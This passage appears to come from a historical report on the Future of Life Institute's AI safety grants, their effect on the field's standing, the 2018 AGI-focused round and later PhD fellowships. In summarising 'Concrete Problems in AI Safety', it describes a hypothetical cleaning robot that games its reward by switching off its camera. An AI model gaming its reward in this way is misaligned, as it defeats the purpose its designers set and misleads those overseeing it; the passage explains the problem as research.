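| August 2015 | NSF letter on self-monitoring systems |
| September 2015 | Earliest start of the grants |
| December 2015 | Musk, Sam Altman and others announce OpenAI |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the ICML workshop |

FLI gave the conference most of the credit. In *2015*, FLI's review of its year, Conn (2015) wrote that "relatively few AI researchers were thinking about AI safety" before the conference, and that essentially everyone there had signed the open letter by the end. The review is publicity, and signing a letter is easy. But FLI had no reason to play down its grants, and it dated the change to the conference, six months before it awarded any.

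Open Philanthropy had a similar impression. When it later gave FLI $100,000 for general support, it explained that the conference had attracted prominent people with no record of interest in AI safety and seemed to have led many of them to take it more seriously.

The conference and the grants are hard to separate completely, because Musk's donation resulted from the conference and paid for most of the grants. Grantees had to produce research and report on it every year, a longer commitment than signing the letter. FLI volunteers also held two dinners in the San Francisco Bay Area to introduce grantees to other machine learning researchers. Most likely, the conference made the subject easier to discuss, and the grants then kept some of the participants working on it.

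Bostrom's book probably influenced the donor as well as the researchers, since Musk had recommended it publicly in the summer of 2014. OpenAI's founders announced pledges of $1 billion, about 140 times the sum that FLI awarded in July. OpenAI talked openly about advanced AI and offered machine learning researchers well-paid jobs, which a three-year grant could not do.

Deep learning is the hardest of these causes to dismiss. As systems began to recognise images, play games and drive cars, their failures became a practical concern for people who had never read Bostrom. Open Philanthropy found deep learning somewhat under-represented among the projects funded in 2015. If AI safety became respectable mainly among deep learning researchers, few of them could have learned about it from a colleague with an FLI grant.

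### Five problems for a cleaning robot

One paper did reach those researchers. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five research problems with the help of an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: it earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
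- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it can't ask the office staff about every object.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that were safe in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

For each problem they reviewed earlier research and proposed experiments. Their treatment of side effects shows the method. Suppose the designers subtract a penalty from the robot's reward for changing the room. If s₀ is the state of the room at the start, sₜ its state at time t, and d a measure of the difference between two states, the simplest penalty is

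d(sₜ, s₀)

A robot with this penalty would also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. The designers could instead compare the room with s′ₜ, the state it would have reached if the robot had stood still:

d(sₜ, s′ₜ)

Now the robot isn't penalised when somebody else moves a chair. But standing still can do harm, for example when the robot is holding a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designers measure difference, since a spinning fan might count as constant or as constantly changing. Amodei and colleagues left these problems open for others to work on.

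Weld had brought much the same problem to FLI, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cited his 1994 paper with Etzioni. The later paper added a version that a student of deep learning could start to test. It also said that readers need not think about superintelligence at all, because discussing accidents in terms of extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". It predicted that the same problems would become more important as AI improved.

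The grants contributed only partly to the paper. Its acknowledgements credit FLI with supporting Christiano, but none of the other five authors. Steinhardt worked on Liang's project (slides by Liang, Steinhardt and Khani, 2017, *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*). The paper describes research on his subject there, estimating a model's errors without labels. It also mentions the cooperative game from Russell's group as one approach to side effects. Amodei had sat on FLI's review panel, and Open Philanthropy thought the process might have strengthened his engagement with safety, but was not confident.

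Three of the paper's authors, including Amodei and Olah, worked at Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, and a fourth worked at OpenAI. Their employers' names probably did more than FLI's to persuade machine learning researchers that the subject was serious. The paper had some connection to the grants, but its influence can't be credited to them alone.

### Was it safety that became respectable?

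Much of this evidence concerns reliability. The NSF wanted systems that know their limits, DARPA wanted systems that explain themselves, and the later survey defined safety so broadly that ordinary good engineering would qualify. In the abstract for the 2017 ICML workshop *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, the organisers wrote about self-driving cars and surgical assistants and hoped to advance "the field of reliability in machine learning". A critic can object that reliability had never been disreputable. If FLI gained acceptance for "safety" by extending the word to cover reliability, professors could use the word freely while the question that worried Musk remained as marginal as before.

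In its 2015 call, the Future of Life Institute described its focus as "a significant expansion in the definition of the field". By "the field" it meant AI as a whole, which had so far studied techniques without regard to their purpose. The institute hoped AI researchers would come to see beneficial results as part of their job. The critic complains that the definition of safety expanded instead.

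Defenders can answer that a broad definition brought the two groups into contact. Dietterich thought an intelligence explosion unlikely and MIRI studied the dangers of extremely capable AI, yet he organised a workshop with two MIRI researchers. They would have found it much harder to agree on a workshop about superintelligence. People who met to discuss distribution shift could go on to harder questions, and the two groups shared some technical problems.

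The reply is plausible, but it implies that at least some researchers who started with reliability later moved on to problems specific to advanced AI. If none did, the critic is right about what the money bought. Ziebart's published work shows no such move. Ermon's case is less clear, because he applied again when FLI made its rules stricter.

### The 2018 round

FLI opened its second competition in December 2017. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) limited it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks. Applicants had to address AGI directly or explain why their work was "a necessary stepping stone" towards making it safe and beneficial. In 2015, any work on robust or beneficial AI had been eligible, and projects likely to be an important first step had received priority. Under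 the new rule, Ermon would have had to show that making AGI safe required something like his improved inference algorithms.

The other changes were smaller. FLI expected to spend about 70% of the money on computer science and related technical subjects, up from 50%, and lowered the typical grant range from $100,000–$500,000 to $50,000–$400,000. It kept the passage about complementing conventional funders and the warning against "fishing for money". *An International Request for Proposals*, FLI's questions and answers for 2015 applicants, contains the same warning in the same words, so it was not a response to anything the first grantees had done.

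FLI explained the AGI rule by saying that the field had grown considerably since 2015 in institutions, research groups and possible funders, but that many of these dealt with short-term problems and few resources went to AGI. It did not cite the breadth of the first round as a reason. Open Philanthropy had published its concern about proposals that were about safety only in name eight months earlier, and FLI's staff had read the text before publication, but no public document shows that this concern influenced the rule.

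FLI's explanation partly supports both sides. If short-term safety research had found other funders by 2017, it had become respectable, as the defenders say. But FLI also conceded that most of the new attention had gone to problems other than those it now considered most neglected. In 2015 it had expected later competitions to focus on the areas that proved most successful, but it chose the neglected area instead.

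The ten awards that Conn listed in July 2018 totaled $2 million. The winners included Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT, Peter Stone of the University of Texas and Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford, who said she hoped to help build algorithms for AGIs that work safely with people. Established academics were evidently willing to take money for research that was openly about AGI. But some had been willing in 2015 too, and one winner, Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University, had studied the theory of general intelligence for many years.

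Ermon's second grant was $100,000 for a project called "Value Alignment and Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning". His move from faster inference to learning what people want appears to be the kind that the defenders' reply requires. But he may have chosen the new subject partly because the new rules left little room for the old one. He also had some experience of inferring preferences, having modelled the choices of East African herders. The second grant is therefore weak evidence that the first had drawn him into the field.

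### Paying students instead of laboratories

FLI's Technical PhD Fellowships, which began in 2021, have the strictest rules of all. They fund research on existential safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophes that would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Under FLI's rules, work such as making sure that autonomous vehicles avoid collisions qualifies only as part of a coherent plan to apply it to existential risk. Verification counts to the extent that it helps people analyse whether a system could cause an existential catastrophe. Platzer's and Ermon's first-year work would have been hard to fit under these rules.

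The fellowships also address two weaknesses of the 2015 grants. They pay tuition and fees for five years, with a $40,000 annual stipend at American, British and Canadian universities, so a student can commit to an unfamiliar subject without relying on a supervisor's other grants. Existing doctoral students are eligible only if they would otherwise have no funding for this research, which is close to the funding test this report uses. FLI does not say that it designed either rule with the 2015 round in mind.

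FLI's attitude to the rest of the field has also changed. In 2015 it wanted mainstream AI researchers, including those at companies, to accept AI safety as a subject. Now, a fellow who joins a company such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Musk's xAI within two years of finishing must agree to give half of their pay to charity, even if they join its safety team. FLI considers such a move harmful on balance if the company is racing to build AGI and isn't pushing for strong, binding regulation.

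More than ten years after the first awards, no historian of the field, funder or grantee seems to have published a full assessment of how the grants affected the field's standing. FLI is reassessing its fellowship programme. It will not take applications in autumn 2026 and has not given a date for reopening the programme.
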